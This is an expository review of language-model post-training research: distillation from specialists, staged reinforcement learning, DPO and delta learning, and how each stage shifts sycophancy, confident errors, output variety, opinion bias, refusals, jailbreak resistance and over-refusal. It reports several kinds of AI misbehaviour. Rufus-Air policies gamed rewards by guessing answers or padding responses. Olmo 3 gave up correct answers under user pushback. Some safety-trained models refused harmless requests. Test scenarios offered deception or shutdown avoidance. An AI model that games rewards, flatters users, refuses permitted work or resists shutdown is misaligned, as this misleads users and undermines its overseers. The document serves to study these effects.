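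The student matched or beat its best teacher on eight of the 12 benchmarks, so Xiaomi overstates the result when it says the student kept the strongest teacher's performance in every domain. On BrowseComp, the student closed less than a third of the gap to its teacher. In creative writing, where the best teacher was the student itself, it got worse. Distillation therefore greatly reduces the trade-offs between skills but does not remove them.

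### Whether skills conflict in a single run

Xiaomi trains specialists mainly to avoid a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes another worse. DeepSeek also says that distillation avoids a performance loss common in mixed reinforcement learning, but presents no comparison alongside the claim. Nvidia instead says that as the number of tasks grows, each one supplies a smaller part of every batch, which weakens its training signal and makes the mixture harder to balance.

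*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares training a model on five skills in one run with training five specialists and merging them. Both approaches start with SFT on Qwen3-4B-Base using 14 million examples, then use GRPO to train mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. The paper tests merging by distillation and by arithmetic on the specialists' weights, a method that needs no further training.

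| Training after SFT | Average on nine benchmarks | GPU-hours after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 0 |
| One mixed run | 61.2 | 10,100 |
| Five specialists, weights combined | 61.0 | 15,800 |
| Five specialists, distillation | 61.6 | 17,200 |

The mixed run came within half a point of distillation with 58% of the GPU-hours. It used half as many training steps as the five specialist runs combined. When the researchers shortened the specialist runs to make the total steps equal, the mixed run scored an average of 4.15 points higher.

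Training on one skill often improved others. Instruction-following training alone raised the AIME 2024 score from 56.0% to 67.8%. But tool use improved little unless the model also trained on tool-use tasks. The researchers also found that mixed training severely weakened the model's ability to check the steps of its own reasoning, a loss that is not visible in the average score.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that instruction-following training had the opposite effect. The model, developed at AMD, has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.8 billion for each token. After SFT and DPO, the team trained it with reinforcement learning on instruction following alone. They then distilled that specialist back into the DPO model, with a frozen copy of the DPO model as the teacher for all other tasks.

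| Checkpoint | IFEval (instructions) | AIME 2025 | GPQA | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 81.5 | 71.4 | 59.4 | 74.4 |
| DPO | 77.1 | 73.2 | 62.7 | 75.0 |
| Instruction-following specialist | 84.1 | 65.2 | 60.9 | 74.0 |
| Distilled model | 83.7 | 73.4 | 61.2 | 75.7 |

The specialist lost eight points on AIME 2025, and distillation recovered them while keeping nearly all the gain in instruction following. This is good evidence that distillation can repair such damage, but weaker evidence that skills conflict, because the specialist's reinforcement learning data contained no mathematics and Liu and colleagues did not try mixing mathematics and instruction-following problems in one run. Their result shows that a model can lose a skill that its training no longer covers. The 4-billion-parameter model may have avoided this loss because its mathematics score started much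 lower, so any training that encouraged careful reasoning could improve it more.

The results from *To Mix or To Merge* do not rule out Nvidia's explanation either, because five skills on a small model are much easier to mix than the many tasks in Nvidia's joint run. Large developers also want different settings for different tasks. Nvidia's joint run allowed responses of up to 64,000 tokens, while its software engineering specialist needed 192,000 and up to 200 turns. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, each with its own length penalty. It is hard to see how one run could use all these settings efficiently, even if the skills do not conflict.

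### Parallel work and pipelines without it

Lambert and Timbers also give an organisational reason. A team that knows how to run SFT and reinforcement learning on one subject can build its specialist without waiting for other teams, whereas in a sequence of stages, changing an early stage means rerunning all the later ones.

Nvidia trained its specialist teachers with different recipes. The software engineering teacher went through SFT, then reinforcement learning on single steps, then reinforcement learning on whole tasks. The search teacher had only SFT, on examples that taught it to discard old search results when it was running out of space. A team can change one recipe without touching the others, but the developer must then run the final distillation again.

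*To Mix or To Merge* reports GPU-hours that give a rough estimate of how much time this could save. If each run had the same number of GPUs and all five specialists trained at once, the slowest specialist and the distillation would together take about 22% less time than the mixed run, but the developer would need five times as many GPUs. That is a reasonable trade for a company with plenty of hardware and a release date to meet, but not for a small laboratory. Nobody seems to have measured how much staff time the arrangement saves.

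Developers have trained several strong models without multi-teacher distillation. In Lambert and Timbers's outline, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with SFT on text and then one joint run of reinforcement learning on text and images. Z.ai trained GLM-5 with reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agent tasks, then for general use. Microsoft built MAI-Thinking-1 by combining three specialist models through SFT on their answers, then applying more reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a distillation stage for Nvidia's Super model but none for Lightning.

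Some developers have moved from training on subjects in sequence towards distillation. Lambert notes that Nvidia trained Nemotron-Cascade on one subject at a time, then added on-policy distillation from several domains for its successor. These examples show that distillation from specialist models is popular and workable, but not that a large model needs it.

### Rufus-Air's eight stages

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail a pipeline that runs strictly in sequence. The Amazon team started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters, and ran SFT followed by seven stages of reinforcement learning. The table shows one target benchmark for each reinforcement learning stage, measured just before and just after it.

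| Stage | Source of the reward | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | checking programs | GPQA-Diamond | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | software tests | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | programs and a language-model judge | Multi-challenge | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| General agent | programs that check a database | τ²-Bench retail | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding agent | software tests | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
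| Search agent | a language-model judge | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | a reward model | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

Every stage improved its target, but the final model may not have needed every stage. The SWE-bench score rose by 2.2 points (11 of the benchmark's 500 problems) after the coding agent stage, but the finished model scored 65.6, the same as before that stage. Chang and colleagues had cut the stage short because they lacked the computing power, so a longer run might have produced a lasting gain. They would have had to run the pipeline without the stage to learn whether it was worth keeping.

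The scores show little sign of serious conflict between skills. The general agent stage raised the GPQA-Diamond score by three points, although it trained only on tool use. The score on Multi-challenge, which tests instructions over several turns, rose from 55.8 after the instruction-following stage to 65.8 in the finished model. But small changes are unreliable, since one checkpoint scored 71.1 on GPQA-Diamond in one evaluation and 73.4 in another.

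Chang and colleagues ordered the stages mainly by how easily the policy could exploit the reward. Rewards from programs came first, and the learned reward model came last so that the policy trained on it for less time. The instruction-following stage came early even though it used a judge model, because its target was close to what the policy already did and the judge had few opportunities to make mistakes.

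Their experience shows why the concern is reasonable. In the search stage, they gave a small bonus for writing a final answer in the right format, and the policy learned to earn it by guessing instead of searching. They removed the bonus and gave positive rewards only after at least two successful tool calls. When they gave the instruction-following judge a list of optional qualities, the model wrote long, repetitive answers that tried to cover them all. In the RLHF stage, training on one unfiltered set of prompts made the model worse at coding and following instructions. DeepSeek had also saved preference rewards for the end of R1's training.

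None of this tests the order itself. Chang and colleagues say that their sequence worked, but that they have not shown it to be the best and did not try specialists with multi-teacher distillation. Their one comparison found that instruction-following training produced larger gains after the reasoning stage than directly after SFT. Placing a stage late also does not protect skills learned earlier, since every stage changes the same weights. Training separate specialists makes the order less important, because an exploited reward harms only one specialist, though the student may still copy that specialist's faults.

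Much of Rufus-Air's ability came from SFT. Before any reinforcement learning, the model scored 90.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 84.2% for the official GLM-4.5-Air, whose training included reinforcement learning. The finished Rufus-Air scored 88.3%, so the seven later stages brought no measurable gain in competition mathematics. The SFT data came from 17 public datasets, and many of the answers were generated by DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and other post-trained models, so Rufus-Air depended on far more training stages than the eight in its own pipeline.

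SFT, which prepared the model for reinforcement learning, also used more compute than any other stage whose compute Chang and colleagues could account for. Three passes over nine million examples took 512 GPUs about 13 days, or roughly 160,000 GPU-hours. Scores on held-out tests stopped improving during the first pass, and the team used a checkpoint from a little over halfway through the run, so a shorter SFT stage might have worked just as well.

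### DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning

DPO is a better example of a stage that uses little compute and prepares the model for a stage that uses much more. It took less than 1% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours, including experiments. The Olmo 3 developers tested its value by starting reinforcement learning from both the SFT and DPO checkpoints, and the runs that started from DPO never ended worse. This is the best published evidence for keeping a middle stage because it compares results after reinforcement learning, not just scores immediately after DPO.

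Liu and colleagues evaluated the released checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model on 12 benchmarks. The average score was 69.3 after SFT and 69.8 after DPO, a gain of only 0.5 points, so DPO would have looked almost useless if judged by the score immediately after it. The average rose to 72.0 after reinforcement learning.

DPO could still help at this point because of delta learning, an idea that Geng and colleagues tested with pairs of responses from weak models. The model learns from how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one, so the chosen response does not have to be better than what the model already writes. Features that both responses share largely cancel out in the DPO update. The rest of the update moves the model from worse answers towards better ones, and it can improve the model beyond the quality of the chosen response.

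For Olmo 3's preference data, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen reasoning and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected reasoning. After extensive SFT, Olmo 3 may gain little from further imitating the larger model, but it can still learn from the contrast between the two. The method also avoids the cost of a judge, because the developer assumes that the larger model's response is better.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found a weakness in this shortcut. If the same two models write every pair, their habits of style also distinguish chosen from rejected responses. Suppose the chosen model uses some feature, such as headings, in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected model uses it in a share $p_r$. Someone who looked only at that feature, and guessed when it did not distinguish the two responses, could identify the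 chosen one with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses headings in 80% of responses and the smaller one in 30%, headings alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time. DPO can then lower its loss by training the model to add headings. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not help, because the difference in style stays the same. When the pairs come from many models, a given habit appears sometimes in the chosen response and sometimes in the rejected one, so it predicts the chosen response less reliably.

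To test this, Curci and colleagues took the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge model had ranked responses from many models, and replaced those responses with ones from a single pair of models. Training on the original data raised the SFT model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while training on the single-pair data lowered it by 0.14 points, averaged over several choices of pair. The original data also did better for six other models of up to 8 billion parameters. Using more models to write the responses, still without a judge, recovered part of the difference for most of the models they trained.

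These results show limits to delta learning but do not refute it. Geng and colleagues had matched *Tülu 3* with pairs from two small models, and the single-pair method also worked in Olmo 3. Curci and colleagues trained mostly older chat models, while Olmo 3 Think was a reasoning model that had already had much more SFT. The Olmo 3 developers also found that pairs ranked by a judge and pairs based on model size provided complementary information, so a developer who has the resources for both has good reason to combine them.

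Instella-MoE had a different problem with the same Olmo 3 preference data. At first, DPO converged normally but left the model less accurate than it was after SFT. Liu and colleagues did not see this drop when they used the recipe on a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. During earlier training, a load-balancing mechanism had adjusted the router so that all the sub-networks were used. This mechanism was too strong for DPO, which changes the other weights very slowly.

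DPO changed the first-choice sub-network for 54% of tokens with load balancing on, but only 5% with it off. With it off, the average score on 12 benchmarks rose from 71.6 after SFT to 72.7 after DPO. Although DPO's loss is simple, it still required turning off load balancing, which no description of DPO would have suggested.

Even the corrected DPO stage made instruction following worse. Instella-MoE's IFEval score fell from 81.5 to 77.1, and Olmo 3 7B's fell from 81.9 to 77.3 after training on the same preference data. Reinforcement learning and distillation then raised Instella-MoE's score to 83.7, which is 6.6 points above the DPO checkpoint but only 2.2 above the SFT checkpoint. About two-thirds of the 6.6-point gain therefore recovered what DPO had lost. Liu and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning directly from the SFT checkpoint, a test that would have shown whether Instella-MoE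 needed DPO.

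## What each stage changes in safety, sycophancy, factual accuracy and variety

The experiments described so far mostly measure skills such as mathematics, programming and following instructions. A training stage can leave those scores almost unchanged and still make a model more likely to give in to a mistaken user or refuse harmless requests. Some researchers have measured such behaviour in the same model after each stage and found large changes, but several of these depend more on the stage's data than on the type of training.

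### Sycophancy after the DPO stage

One form of sycophancy is giving up a correct answer because the user objects to it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured this in the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version of Olmo 3. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that the model could answer correctly, then replied with one of 11 objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research proves the answer wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. RLVR left the rate about the same.

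Olmo 3's DPO data had two main parts. Nearly half were the delta learning pairs, with Qwen3-32B's responses chosen over Qwen3-0.6B's. For most of the others, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from a pool of 23 models. Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with different versions of the data:

| DPO data | Rate of giving in |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12% |
| Full Olmo 3 dataset | 32% |
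| Delta learning pairs only | 35% |
| Delta learning pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

The last two runs used the same two teacher models and loss, and only the labels differed. Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and DPO passed that difference on to the student. Across 15 runs with different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Training on only the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged raised the student's rate less than half as much as training on the full dataset.

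Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the pairs were conversations with more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs, and none of those showed an assistant wrongly backing down. A language model judged that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user's stated view, so the pairs did not favour agreement in general. Removing up to 60,000 pairs with a method that had worked against a different unwanted behaviour did not reduce sycophancy. About 75,000 randomly chosen delta learning pairs were enough to produce as much sycophancy as the full dataset.

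The size of the increase also depends on the type of loss. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the rate by less than half as much as DPO did, while six other preference losses, including SimPO and ORPO, raised it at least as much as DPO. Merging SFT and preference training into one ORPO stage would therefore not have avoided the problem.

But preference training does not always have this effect. In *Tülu 3*, whose preference pairs came from many models and a judge, the rate fell slightly after DPO. When Blank and colleagues rebuilt those pairs with the two Qwen3 teachers, the rate more than doubled. A developer can reduce the risk by drawing responses from many models, or by checking how readily two teachers give in before using them as a pair. All the student models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the test covered only factual multiple-choice questions.

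### Confident false answers

A wrong answer does more harm when the model assigns it a high probability, because software that refers uncertain answers to a person will let it through. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted confident wrong answers at each training stage of the 8-billion-parameter *Tülu 3* model. They asked 22,267 short factual questions and called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

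| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common, the increase that Huang and colleagues emphasise, but confident correct answers also became nearly four times as common. A confident answer was about three times as likely to be wrong after RLVR as in the base model, which is the more useful comparison for someone who relies on the model's confidence. DPO added the most confident errors (363), followed by RLVR (231) and SFT (195).

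Asking a model the same question several times is a common way to catch errors, since a model that is guessing tends to vary its answer. This became much less useful after post-training. A measure of how much the repeated answers differ in meaning scored 0.78 at separating right from wrong answers in base models but only 0.51 in post-trained ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

Each *Tülu 3* stage used its own data, so these counts cannot show whether the data or the loss was responsible. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the data fixed and trained a Mistral-7B chat model with DPO for several passes. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. Because the DPO loss always favours a wider gap between the chosen and rejected responses, the researchers put a ceiling $M$ on the gap:

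$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\min(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r),\;M)\big)$$

Once the difference in implicit reward reaches the ceiling $M$, the pair no longer changes the model. The ceiling is lower for prompts on which the reference model was uncertain. With the ceiling, confident errors after eight passes fell to 1,559. After a single pass it made little difference, with 1,591 errors compared with 1,630. Letting the difference in reward grow without limit therefore seems to matter mainly in long DPO runs and probably explains little of the rise in ordinary ones.

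The study's tables are inconsistent about whether post-training raised or lowered overall accuracy for the same model families, so the study does not establish that post-trained models have less knowledge.

### Variety mostly lost by the end of SFT

Post-trained models often give much the same response each time someone repeats an open-ended request. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) looked for the stage where this begins. They sampled the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of two Tülu 3 and two Olmo 3 models, collecting 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical.

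For most requests, the responses already had an average similarity above 0.7 after SFT, and many read like paraphrases of one another. DPO and RLVR raised the similarity only slightly. The requests with the most uniform responses after SFT almost always had the most uniform responses after the later stages. Stopping after SFT would therefore preserve little extra variety.

Base models do not reliably answer requests, so Fortier and colleagues could not give them the same test and had them complete metaphors instead. Given a plain opening, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the same opening followed "Sure! Happy to help.", the model compared time to a river in 87% of its completions, and the Olmo 3 base model compared it to a thief in 85%. Some of the uniformity therefore exists before post-training and appears when the model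 writes like an assistant.

One experiment tested what SFT adds by fine-tuning the Llama base model on most of LIMA's examples plus a few dozen metaphors. Adding one metaphor per topic was enough to strengthen a comparison the model already favoured, which then appeared in 48% to 92% of its outputs. A single example of an unusual metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect.

A large SFT dataset in which one teacher's habits recur thousands of times could plausibly teach a model new habits. In Fortier and colleagues' own results, the model learned the sandwich metaphor after five to seven repetitions, so their conclusion that SFT data can amplify uniformity but not introduce it is too strong.

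If SFT mainly exposes a narrow preference the model already had, skipping it may not keep the model varied. Another option is to use the base model alongside the post-trained one. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) finds that post-training narrows the range of likely continuations most sharply near the start of a response. The paper's method, BACO, switches between the two models token by token and offers a better trade-off between variety and quality than adjusting a single model's settings. It adds no training stage, but the developer has to run two models.

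### Opinions under five training sequences

Training data can also contain more of one group's opinions than another's. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how such an imbalance affects models trained with different sequences of stages. They used US survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differed. For each pair of groups they built 11 training sets, in which the share of examples with the first group's answer ranged from 0% to 100%.

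Researchers trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with SFT alone, or with SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both in either order. In the first experiment, only the last stage used imbalanced data. After all five sequences, the models' opinions exaggerated that imbalance on reworded versions of the training questions. The effect was strongest after SFT alone and after sequences that ended with DPO, and weakest when GRPO came last, especially after DPO. When the models reasoned before answering, their opinions stayed much closer to the proportions in the data.

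The second experiment started with models that already favoured one party. Another round of SFT on roughly balanced data made them neutral. DPO on balanced data barely changed them, and making them neutral required a clear majority of examples from the other side. Some sequences that included GRPO could not restore neutrality with any mixture of examples.

The DPO result follows from the loss. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and A is the chosen one in a share $q$ of the pairs. With enough data, DPO reaches its lowest loss when

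$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_\theta(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the data are balanced, the last factor is 1 and the model keeps its original preference. With $\beta=0.1$, a model that starts at 99 to 1 in favour of A becomes neutral only if B is the chosen answer in about 61% of the pairs. The same formula explains the exaggeration, since a neutral model trained on data in which 60% of the pairs favour A would end up choosing A about 98% of the time.

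SFT has no reference model in its loss, so balanced data push the model towards an even split from any starting point. SFT also exaggerated imbalances, even when Liu and colleagues used each model's full probabilities and not just its top answer. The lack of a reference model does not explain this.

GRPO has trouble for a different reason, because a group of responses provides no training signal when they all give the same answer. If a model gives answer A 99% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight responses contain only A.

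A developer who wants to correct a bias late in a pipeline would therefore do better with SFT than with DPO or GRPO, though SFT is also among the methods that most exaggerate imbalances in a dataset. Distillation can also pass on bias, since student models picked up their teachers' political and social preferences from training on ordinary tasks, with no opinion questions in the data.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and over-refusal

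Safety tests usually measure two kinds of failure. A model may comply with a harmful request, perhaps because of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around its refusals). It may also refuse a harmless request that sounds dangerous, which is called over-refusal.

Later stages can remove refusals that SFT taught, even when their data have nothing to do with safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026), a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model learned to refuse harmful requests during SFT. DPO on UltraFeedback's general preference pairs then reduced its refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points. Starting from the same SFT checkpoint, GRPO on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers reduced it by 16.9 points. Neither stage rewarded refusing, so nothing in the training preserved the behaviour as the weights changed.

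Preference training on safety data can have the opposite effect. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), DPO gave the strongest resistance to two kinds of jailbreak of all the methods compared, both before and after further fine-tuning on harmless data. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary SFT, SFT with written reasoning added to the answers, and ORPO. The results for Gemma-2-9B show what each method costs:

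| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 0.0% | 31.6% |

ORPO stopped the model from answering any of these harmful requests, but it still refused almost a third of the harmless ones. Adding reasoning to the SFT data brought most of the safety gain and nearly eliminated refusals of harmless requests, without adding a stage. The reasoning helped less on WildJailbreak, another test, which uses jailbreaks. Gemma's failure rate there fell only from 44.2% to 38.6%.

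*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) also reports more over-refusal after preference training. A model trained with DPO responded properly to 64.0% of the harmless requests in one test, compared with 96.4% for a model trained only with SFT. The two models learned from different data, so DPO may not be the cause.

DPO on safety data sometimes fails altogether. Besides the likelihood displacement that made two models refuse less, a small dataset may be too weak to change a strong habit. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to teach a small Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse with DPO. One run had nearly perfect training statistics, yet the model refused none of the 16 harmful test requests. The statistics are based on comparing two fixed responses, but whether the model complies depends largely on the first few words it generates, so developers need to check refusals in freely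 generated text.

Removing a preference stage can therefore make a model safer or less safe. Dropping a stage whose data have no safety examples may preserve the refusals the model learned in SFT. But if the model learns to resist jailbreaks in that stage, the developer needs to provide that training elsewhere.

### Putting safety data earlier

Some researchers have moved safety training to before SFT, in the hope that it will survive later stages. Lu and colleagues changed only the last 500 million tokens of their model's pretraining, about 1% of the total. One copy read ordinary web text, and the other read descriptions of harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. After identical SFT, the two copies refused at about the same rate. They then responded very differently to the same further training:

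| Last pretraining text | Refusal rate lost in DPO | Refusal rate lost in GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 32.2 points | 16.9 points |
| Safety text | 24.0 points | 6.1 points |

The safety text had to come last, because most of the protection disappeared when another 500 million tokens of web text followed it. With the same 500 million tokens, the protection also shrank as earlier pretraining increased, from 9.1 points in a model with 49 billion tokens to about 0.5 points in one with 4 trillion, which is closer to a modern model. The copy trained on safety text also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier measured at most a weak reduction in how harmful its responses were.

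*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more lasting effect in Qwen3 base models, which have had far more pretraining. Each base model wrote its own training examples from 185,000 safety and general prompts. In these examples, the model reasons about what the user wants, the relevant facts and the possible consequences. Another model filtered out poor examples. Mid-training on about 200 million tokens of these examples reduced the share of successful attacks on the 4-billion-parameter model from 34.1% to 6.6%, before any SFT. The next table shows the share after SFT.

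| 4B model before SFT | SFT with safety examples | SFT without safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| After safety mid-training | 5.5% | 7.6% |

The advantage also persisted after GRPO. Leaving safety prompts and rewards out of the reinforcement learning run lowered the base model's final safety score by 13.2 points, but the mid-trained model's by only 1.4. When the prompt mixture contained only unsafe prompts, no attacks succeeded, but over-refusal rose sharply and general performance fell. A mixture in which a quarter of the prompts were unsafe gave the best balance.

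Zhao and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the stage from that of its data by using the same reasoning examples either for SFT or for mid-training. Attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time after SFT and 7.5% after mid-training. Both runs started from the same base model and trained it to predict the same examples, so the gap must come from how the researchers set up the runs and is not strong evidence for training earlier. One difference is that the mid-training loss covers every token, including the prompts. The 22.8% is also surprisingly high, since ordinary SFT on about 10,000 self-written examples reached 10.8% in the main comparison, so a well-tuned SFT stage might achieve much of what this mid-training did.

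Other projects aim to change the model's own choices. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, including one for which about 1% of the training text was synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI system behaves well in a high-stakes situation. They tested the models on scenarios that offered two actions, one of them bad, such as deceiving someone or avoiding a shutdown. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a prompt telling the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on these documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

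The documents lowered average scores on seven skill benchmarks by two to four points. Adding them only in the last 1% of base model training worked nearly as well as including them throughout, with 15.2% bad choices compared with 13.2%. The researchers had written the documents around the same kinds of scenario as the test questions, but the base model also improved on questions they had written no documents for, with bad choices falling from 40% to 6%. Tice and colleagues did not test whether the effect persists after RLVR.

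Safety data about one kind of risk may not reduce another. When Zhao and colleagues used documents from this project in mid-training, 14.5% of attacks succeeded after SFT without safety examples, slightly more than the 13.6% for a model trained without them. The documents are about an AI system's own decisions, which probably explains why they did little to stop users from misusing the model.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) found that when a model is trained on reflections about principles matters more for its values than for its resistance to jailbreaks. The study added short first-person reflections, based on a written set of principles, to about 10% of the documents used to pretrain a 3-billion-parameter model. One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and another only near the end. After the same SFT, both resisted jailbreaks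 better than models without reflections, and the model that got them late resisted best. Only the model trained on them throughout ranked truthfulness and justice above other values and made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas.

This seems to conflict with the success of late training in the work by Tice and colleagues. Late training may have been enough there because their documents resembled the test scenarios much more closely. The benefits found by Minder and colleagues also shrank when the SFT answers did not express the same persona, so a developer cannot add values in pretraining and then use any convenient SFT dataset. Minder and colleagues applied no preference training or reinforcement learning afterwards, so it is unknown whether the values would persist through those stages.

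Moving safety training earlier therefore does not clearly simplify a pipeline, since it adds data and often a mid-training run. In most of these experiments, the best results still came from models whose SFT included safety examples. The main benefit of starting earlier is that later stages may undo less of the safety training.

### What a developer gives up with the reward model

A developer who chooses DPO also gives up the other uses of a separate reward model.

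Developers can test a separate reward model before a policy trains on its scores, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. They could give it pairs in which one response corrects a user's mistake and the other agrees with it. If the agreeing response scores higher, they can fix the preference data before starting reinforcement learning. DPO's implicit reward is a poor substitute because it is often less accurate on unfamiliar wording and is available only after the policy has changed.

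This early warning is more useful before a long reinforcement learning run than before DPO. A DPO run uses so little compute that a developer can train the policy, test it for sycophancy and repeat the stage if the result is bad. Fixing a fault found after the longer run takes far more compute.

A reward model can also select training data, as Meta's did for Llama 3, and rank answers for other projects. Fortier and colleagues used *Tülu 3*'s reward model to pick the best checkpoint in their metaphor experiments, although they were training a different model on different data. Someone who trains with DPO can download a reward model for these tasks or use a general language model as a judge, but neither will necessarily match the preferences in the developer's own data. Filtering might not have prevented Olmo 3's sycophancy, because no small set of examples caused it and a tool that scores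 responses one at a time might have found nothing to remove.

Separate scores, such as those from Llama 2's helpfulness and safety reward models, make it easier to manage conflicts between goals. A developer can see whether a response failed because it was dangerous or useless. They can also choose how to combine the scores, for example by giving safety priority whenever its score falls below a threshold, and change that rule without collecting new labels. An ordinary preference pair has a single label, so the labeler has already settled the trade-off. To change the balance in DPO, the developer has to relabel the pairs or change their mixture, then train again.

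Despite these advantages, a policy can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, which is why DeepSeek and Amazon saved preference rewards for the end of training. Sycophancy can spread in the same way. Blank and colleagues describe work by Shapira and others showing that if preference data consistently favour responses that match the user's view, a reward model can learn to reward agreement in general. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the tendency to agree.

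Dropping the reward model means the policy can no longer over-optimise it, but any bias in the preference data remains, and DPO can over-optimise that bias too. A developer who keeps a reward model can at least look for the fault in one place and retrain that model. But testing the reward model before the run is not enough, because the policy gradually moves away from the responses that model was trained on. The developer also has to check the scores during training by having people or an independent judge assess the current policy's responses.
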